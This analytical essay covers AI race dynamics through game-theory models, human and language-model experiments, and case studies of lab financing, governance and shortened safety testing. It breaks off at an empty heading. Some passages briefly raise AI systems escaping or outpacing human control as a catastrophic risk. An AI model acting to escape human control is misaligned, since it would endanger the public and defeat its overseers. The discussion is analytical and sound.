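Few governments are considering a complete halt, so a model of pausing may not fit the choices they face. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk reduction. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

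Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). When this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller, the game is what the researchers call a coordination game, with the same structure as a stag hunt. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 0, and x is 0.3, accelerating alone gains a country 20, so restraint can hold if each country loses more than 20 from the shared danger.

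The condition resembles the essay's crossover, since both compare the private gain from defecting with the harm to oneself. Its practical advantage is that policy might change x. If rushing gave a country only a 55 percent chance of being first, the gain in the example would fall from 20 to 5, and a much smaller danger would make restraint stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also finds that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

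Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Restraint can last even when a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development benefits both countries more in the meantime than mutual haste. It weakens as AGI approaches because little time remains to punish a country that accelerates.

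In every version, a country that believes its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, because every version assumes the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list added danger from a second accelerating country as a possible extension. If that danger lowered the second country's payoff by more than 20 in the example, the country would do better to stay at the baseline pace whatever its rival did. The essay's author agrees in a reply to a commenter that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing could become the only equilibrium when the danger is high enough.

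### When a rival is expected to deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) seems to reach the opposite result. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe. In the notation used above, with I for the cost of deploying, the first player expects (1 − q)W − q|D| − I. The player who waits wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe if there is one, so it expects −q|D|. Because the catastrophe term is the same in both amounts, it cancels out, and each player deploys if (1 − q)W is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

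If the prize is 10, the loss from doom is 90, q is 20 percent and the deployment cost is 4, deploying is worth −14 and waiting is worth −18. Doubling the loss from doom to 180 lowers these values to −32 and −36, so deploying is still better by 4.

In this example, a player with no rival would deploy only for a prize above 27.5, but a player who fears being second would deploy for any prize above 5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. Doubling the loss from doom widens the region, because the prize needed to justify the danger rises to 50. The lower threshold stays at 5, so players who fear being second are no keener to deploy than before.

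A higher chance of catastrophe discourages deployment somewhat, because it lowers the expected value of the prize. Raising that chance, q, from 20 to 60 percent raises the lower limit from 5 to 10. Tan's claim that greater danger does not deter deployment therefore applies more to the severity of a catastrophe than to its likelihood.

The same cancellation occurs in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the column where the rival builds, qD appears in both cells, so doom does not affect the choice. The crossover comes from the column where the rival pauses and building creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Tan's model has no such column, because whenever one player waits, the other deploys.

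Tan draws this distinction when discussing Abraham and colleagues. Their model covers the period before a race, when each side can still choose whether to cooperate, whereas Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. But even during a race, players may not be certain that a rival will deploy. Suppose a player in the example thinks that if it waits, the rival will deploy with probability r, and otherwise nobody will. Waiting is then worth −18r, and deploying is better only if r is above 78 percent. If the loss from doom is 180, r must be above 89 percent, so greater danger again deters a player that has some doubt about its rival.

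That calculation keeps Tan's assumption that the follower loses only the prize. If the follower also lost 10 from being dominated by a rival, a player would deploy once r passed 54 percent. Someone who thinks a competitor is almost certain to go ahead, or who dreads that competitor's victory, will therefore behave much as Tan predicts. The model also compares payoffs at a single moment. It assumes that more research time makes AGI safer, but Tan leaves the value of waiting for that research to future work.

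The two results can both be true of the same companies. A lab that sees its rivals continuing has little reason to stop by itself, and the prospect of a larger catastrophe may not give it one. The same lab might still keep an agreement to pause, even though it would never pause alone. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes changing the payoffs by making labs liable for unsafe deployment and having them share the prize. In a stag hunt, however, a pause can work without changing the payoffs if it changes what each lab expects the others to do.

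Grace questions whether a developer should race even when its rival is certain to. In one of her models, two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of the benefit of each player's safety work also reaches the other. Unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the rival puts everything into capabilities, the other player does best to put everything into safety. That player then has no chance of being first, but making the rival's AGI safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace considers the model flawed and uses it mainly to show how easily the answer changes. Even so, it shows that the advice to match a racing rival assumes one developer's safety research does little for another's AI.

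### When developers copy whoever is ahead

Companies may also imitate competitors that seem to be doing well, without calculating what those competitors will do next. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that behave this way. Pairs of developers race for a large prize. An unsafe developer skips precautions and works s times as fast as a safe one, but with some probability a disaster wipes out its winnings. Developers tend to adopt the strategy of those who earn more.

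In the model, two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only if they avoid disaster. When the prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, developers as a group do better if all are safe, provided the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation leads them to safety only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). The range between these limits is called the dilemma zone, because developers would earn more if all were safe, yet imitation leads them to be unsafe. If s is 1.5, the zone covers risks from about 33 to 78 percent.

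*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, gives a compact version of the payoffs that can be used to calculate examples. The values below are shares of the prize per round of safe development, for s = 1.5, and leave out the small costs and earnings along the way. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets roughly 0.

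| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Where imitation leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe, and both earn more that way |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Unsafe, though both would earn more if safe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Unsafe, though both would earn more if safe |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Safe |

At 50 percent the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent they form a stag hunt, because an unsafe developer earns less than 0.50 against a safe one. The change happens at 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent. Between 67 and 78 percent, two developers that trusted each other could both stay safe, but imitators would still drift away from safety, because they copy whatever earns more against a mixture of safe and unsafe competitors, and being unsafe still earns more in that range. Assurance alone could therefore fix some races in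 the dilemma zone, provided the developers think ahead.

These percentages look far less alarming than the essay's crossover of 10 or 1 percent partly because the models involve different kinds of disaster. In the main version of Han and colleagues' model, the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster, and there is no further harm. That is no worse than losing the race, so caution is the better strategy only when the risk is very high. The model also counts only the developers' earnings as welfare. Its finding that speed is best below 33 percent could apply to a risky commercial product, but it does not support accepting a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill bystanders.

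Han and colleagues report that the zones for a short race stay the same when participants share the setback. Adding developers enlarges the dilemma zone, because a bigger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, they find that developers can instead be more cautious than is good for their earnings. They also tested a strategy that starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move. Such reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it did not improve safety in a short race. This is a reason for caution about RAND's more hopeful result for repeated choices, which depends on AGI being far enough away for retaliation to hurt.

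### When rivals disagree about the danger

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives both sides the same q. Real competitors have different estimates, and the lower one can determine the outcome. Suppose again that winning is worth 10 and doom costs 90. One lab puts the chance of doom at 5 percent and its rival puts it at 20. The first lab will build regardless of what the rival does. The rival would have kept an agreement to pause, but it knows the first lab won't, so it builds too. By its own estimate, it expects to lose 18 by building and 26 by pausing alone.

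Two worried labs can each underestimate how worried the other is. If both privately put the danger at 20 percent but each suspects the other of putting it at 5 percent, neither can expect a pause to last. Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on both sides sharing an assessment of the risks and knowing that they share it. They leave differing perceptions to later research, although that case probably describes the present better than their main model does.

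Lab leaders' public statements are limited evidence of whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis "non-negligible", and concludes that cooperation with China is possible in principle if the labs' own views are right. But a leader who puts the chance at 10 percent and thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good is exactly at the crossover, and would need to be nearly certain that a rival would pause before pausing too. "Not zero" could fall on either side of the crossover. A company that wants its competitors to slow down also has a reason to exaggerate the danger, so competitors may discount even an honest warning.

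Disagreement about who is careful can be worse than disagreement about the technology. Tan considers a player who believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting, because waiting appears to make it more likely. In the earlier example, deploying was better than waiting by 4. If the player thinks its own AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing doom and its rival's has a 30 percent chance, the advantage rises to 13. The advantage grows further as doom gets worse, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry.

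Two labs can each believe that the other would be less careful, and at least one of them must be wrong. In Time, Grace compares the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because Bob might, and Bob would be less careful. A founder does not need to be greedy to believe this about a rival, and a conscientious one may be especially prone to it. Replacing that founder with someone more modest about their own lab's safety could slow the race even if the prize and the rivals stayed the same.

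A limited AI disaster could bring estimates of the danger closer together, but the models differ on what would follow. Tan predicts that such a warning would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the essay's model, an accident that raised both sides' estimates from 5 percent to 20 percent would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Even then, each side would need to believe that the accident had frightened the other equally.

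## What experiments on simulated AI races show

The models described so far assume that developers either calculate their best move or copy whoever earns more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to compete in a simplified race and recorded when they took risks. The game is a version of the one in Han and colleagues' simulations of developers who imitate others.

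### A race for two pounds

The researchers recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each participant represented a company competing with one other participant's to develop a technology, which the instructions did not identify as AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

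The company that went further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe development also earned slightly more per round: 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe development. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and kept the points they had earned each round.

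The researchers' formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is better for each player and for the pair, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs form a stag hunt, in which a player whose rival stays safe does best by staying safe too. But players could change their choice every round, which gave them an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. That player would average about 99 points, compared with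 59 for staying safe throughout.

### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected participants to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and participants' attitudes to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. At that rate, a winner in the 90 percent version had about an even chance of losing everything. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by which of six gambles they picked, did not predict their behavior in it.

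After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10 percent version, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is significantly higher than in the other two versions in a simple comparison, but it is weak evidence that the lower risk caused the difference. The three versions ran on different dates, and 69 percent of the participants in the 10 percent version came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

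A person's choice of gamble shows only how they treat their own money. It does not measure dishonesty or willingness to endanger other people for profit, which are among the faults that critics see in lab leaders. The results therefore do not rule out that character matters as well as the race.

### Answering a rival's last move

The researchers then searched for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. They chose these analyses after the predictions had failed, so the results are more likely to be coincidences than results predicted in advance.

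Participants' choices were most clearly linked to the rival's previous move. When a participant had just played Safe and was about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a regression coefficient of 0.607). A participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time.

The size of this response depends on the method. The preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a coefficient of 0.282 (an odds ratio of 1.3) that narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Two players who react to each other for several rounds come to resemble each other, which makes it hard to separate the effect of that history from a response to the latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these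 associations as proof of cause and effect.

They also point out that people copy each other's last moves in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the pattern is not unique to races. If a rival copies careless moves, it should also copy careful ones, provided it can see them.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis also includes the participant's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. Simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position for all situations, show no tendency for participants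 who were behind to take more risk.

Falling behind could still push players toward unsafe moves. Because unsafe moves put a player ahead, players who are more willing to take risks tend to become leaders, which could hide the effect of falling behind. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start could separate the effect of a player's position from that of their willingness to take risks.

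Participants whose first move was Unsafe also had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later. Early moves may influence how the rest of a race is played, or some people may be more willing to take risks throughout.

These patterns explain only a small part of what people did. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data and trained a statistical model to predict each person's next move from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the risk and the round. The model scored 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

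### Which strategies the race rewards

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players tend to switch between four strategies according to which earn more. Always Safe and Always Unsafe repeat the same move every round. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then also copies the rival's previous move.

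When players respond strongly to earnings, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent. Always Safe does badly at every risk level. Against an Always Safe player, a Conditionally Antisocial Safe player makes one unsafe move, stays half a step ahead and wins with little risk. But when two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players meet, each copies the other's unsafe opening move, and both stay unsafe for the whole race.

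Conditionally Safe does well at 90 percent partly because only the winner faces the setback. Against an unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind to the end and keeps its small earnings. In a real race, coming second would not protect a company from a shared catastrophe.

Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of this version of the model predicts unsafe play 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels. The model matches their behavior best when its players respond only weakly to earnings and switch strategies at random 5 percent of the time. The model shows how copying could keep a race unsafe, but it predicts poorly how people respond to rising risk.

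### Without a rival, or with a shared danger

Every participant in the race experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, someone certain of the prize would have had almost no financial reason to choose Unsafe, since each unsafe move gained about 3 pence and put more than £2 at risk. Competition would explain most of the 56 percent rate of unsafe choices in the experiment if people playing alone chose Unsafe 10 percent of the time, but boredom or confusion would be a better explanation if they chose it 50 percent of the time.

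Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, compared people with and without competition, though not in a technology race. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment with a competitive version and a control version, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments. Most of the experiments measured cheating, generosity or donations to charity. On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by 0.085 of a standard deviation. That would put the typical competitor's behavior at about the 47th percentile of people who did not compete.

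The effect of competition on behavior varied widely between designs. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about a third of experiments like these. So no single design, including the race experiment, can reliably show how competition affects behavior in general.

The small average effect is stronger evidence against the idea that competition corrupts people than against the structural claim. As in the fishing captains example, the structural claim doesn't require anyone's morals to change.

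Each player in the race experiment also faced a private risk instead of a shared one. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an earlier experiment with a shared loss. Six people started with €40 each and had ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. If they failed, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent. Most groups failed, including about half of those facing the 90 percent risk, although everyone could have contributed €20 and kept the other €20.

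*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high. A shared danger can therefore make people more careful, but often not careful enough to avoid it. The game offered no prize for being ahead. Most of the theoretical models combine such a prize with a catastrophe that everyone shares, but neither experiment did.

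### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues put seven language models in the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. All but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were small, inexpensive models. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human rate of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

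For people and the five smaller models, unsafe play at each maximum risk was as follows. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

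The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no steady trend. Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with risk. After the first round, it almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Those choices also give the higher payoff when both players act alike.

People varied much more than copies of one model did. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but didn't respond to its rival as people did. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was among the worst predictors for both GPT models.

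The team also added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Under identical incentives, the outcome depended heavily on the model and the attitude described in its prompt. This counts against the idea that a race produces the same behavior whoever takes part. These results are limited evidence about companies, because a language model has no money of its own to lose and no investors who can replace it.

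Only the two GPT models played in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time at those group sizes, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results cannot settle the theoretical dispute about whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races and the round payments changed along with the number of players.

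Some models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent. The larger Claude models may do far better.

A model that is careful against its own copy may also be acting out of habit. Huynh and colleagues gave five language models a version of the shared-loss game. Four contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. When scripted partners contributed nothing, so the group was certain to fail, no model consistently kept its money. Such a model would look cooperative in a race against itself but could fall behind an uncooperative rival.

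### Players who work on AI

The participants in these experiments were not company leaders and had only £2 at stake. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, whose players were closer to the real decisions. Teams act as governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI, and an unsafe system built by any team can ruin the outcome for all of them. Between 2020 and 2024 the facilitators ran 43 games, including four for groups from AI companies. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

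The facilitators report that the company teams generally ended up racing. These teams stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. When all research was public, a race almost always developed, which fits the theoretical warning that knowing rivals' strength can be dangerous. Even teams that had agreed to slow down often deceived one another.

The expert players' behavior is suggestive, but the race was partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and one of its purposes was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped create the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games.

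## How commercial pressure reaches safety decisions inside companies

A frontier lab has hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, most of it other people's, compared with two pounds for players in the race experiment. That money affects safety through ordinary business decisions. Labs need outside capital to pay for the enormous computing power that the best models require. Investors supply it because they expect growth, which depends on releasing better models on time. Much of the safety testing comes shortly before release, when a delay is most expensive.

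### What it costs to stay in the race

Goldman Sachs forecasts that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single financing round (Richmond, 2026, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*), and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a round that valued it at $965 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open*).

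OpenAI and Anthropic now both plan to sell shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, and The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported a target valuation of up to $1 trillion. By September, Mills was describing both planned listings as multi-trillion-dollar. When Anthropic (2026) published its registration statement on October 26, it had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

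Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so the company needs to keep growing quickly or keep raising money.

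A safety team that asks to hold back a new model for three months is asking for something very expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter. If the delay cost the company one quarter of growth at that rate, its revenue in the next quarter would be roughly $7.5 billion lower. The true cost would probably be smaller, because old models also win new customers.

Anthropic could afford a delay, however. Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its hurry therefore comes less from fear of bankruptcy than from fear of losing ground. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to take over the work of building better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei has warned that the same process could outpace human control.

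Investors add to this fear because they value the labs mainly on future success. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models, both to justify their valuations and to keep customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. The companies have also competed to go public first. Analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought the order could be decisive, because investors might not want two such large offerings at once.

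These figures show a motive for haste, but only part of it comes from competition. A monopolist that owed $800 billion for computing power would also want to release products quickly. Competition makes a delay worse because some customers lost to rivals may never come back.

### Nonprofit control and public-benefit status

OpenAI's founders anticipated this problem and set the organization up as a nonprofit in 2015. When it needed more capital in 2019, they created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, at 100 times their money for the first backers, and warned them that it might be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. In principle, the board could stop a profitable product or dismiss a chief executive without asking investors.

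The board used that power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

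OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 is weak evidence that competition overrode a safety decision. A review for OpenAI by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is better evidence that competition for staff limited the board's power. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but doing so could have emptied the company because a rival employer was ready to hire its staff. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left the board, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

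Investors then pressed OpenAI to change its structure. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors.

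The attorneys general secured some protections. Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and a safety committee under the nonprofit can halt a release. These formal powers are stronger than those at most companies, but the 2023 board also had strong formal powers. A better test would be whether the committee ever halts the release of a model that a competitor is about to match.

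Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, must weigh shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less for that reason. This legal form protects directors who choose caution but does not require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public whom an unsafe model might harm cannot.

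Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and help choose its board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Much of the protection therefore depends on the founders' character. Employees, many of whom own shares, could also decide the outcome of a dispute, as they did at OpenAI.

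Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of the risks, but it doesn't oblige the company to slow down.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that December that wrong answers posed a greater reputational risk to Google than to a small startup, according to CNBC. Meanwhile, managers declared a "code red". In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept and to speed up reviews of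 whether its products were fair and ethical. Google opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public in March.

The *New York Times* reported that two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for such reviews, overruled a finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to their document. Google released Bard as a limited experiment with warnings.

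This case comes unusually close to the comparison needed to test whether competition itself causes unsafe development. The company kept the same chief executive and much the same technology, but changed its behavior within four months of a rival's release. Greed or recklessness among its leaders cannot easily explain the timing, since they had held the product back until then.

Google's executives may also have reasonably concluded from ChatGPT that chatbots were less dangerous than they had seemed. Millions of people used it even though it made things up, and the public mostly tolerated this. However, planning to "recalibrate" acceptable risk means planning to accept more risk, which is different from finding that there is less. The reviewers' objections also suggest that the evidence about Bard had not reassured everyone. Competition best explains the timing. But the harms in question were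 mostly false or offensive answers, and a company might be less willing to give in to competitive pressure if the risk were catastrophic.

### Less time for testing at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team that tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its May 2024 release had about a week, according to the *Washington Post*. Employees said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

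The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. The model launched on May 13, the day before the conference opened. If the report is right, executives set the deadline around a rival's event, and testers had to fit their work into the time that remained. This is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than a short testing period alone, which could equally reflect bad planning or confidence that the model was harmless.

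In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Its sources, eight people familiar with the process, blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can explain some of the reduction in testing time, because a company that has built a set of tests can rerun them quickly. It is a weaker explanation for the short time given to outside testers, who use their own methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had examined OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time before its release that month. The best way to settle the question would be to compare what the shorter tests missed with what the longer ones caught. One tester of GPT-4 told the *Financial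 Times* that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into testing.

Safety teams can also go without the computing power they need. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the company never delivered it and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This case is clearer evidence of commercial pressure than of competition, because customers' demand for computing power would leave less for research even at a company with no rivals.

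### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for and guards against catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to publicly disclose the adjustment. It also promised that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

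Critics took OpenAI's clause as a sign of a race to the bottom. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 already contained a similar provision, a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In Tan's model, the catastrophe cancels out of a lab's decision for the same reason, because the lab adds little to the danger.

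The reasoning is sound only if a second dangerous system adds little risk beyond the first. That may be true for some information, since a recipe that one chatbot has revealed is no longer secret. The reasoning is less convincing for systems that might escape human control, because each one is another chance for something to go wrong.

Both clauses show that the companies expected to face a choice about lowering their safeguards because of a rival, though neither proves that a company has done so. The clauses also make that choice easier for outsiders to study. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce an adjustment, it will have to identify competition as the reason, which companies otherwise rarely do.

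### Anthropic's commitment to pause

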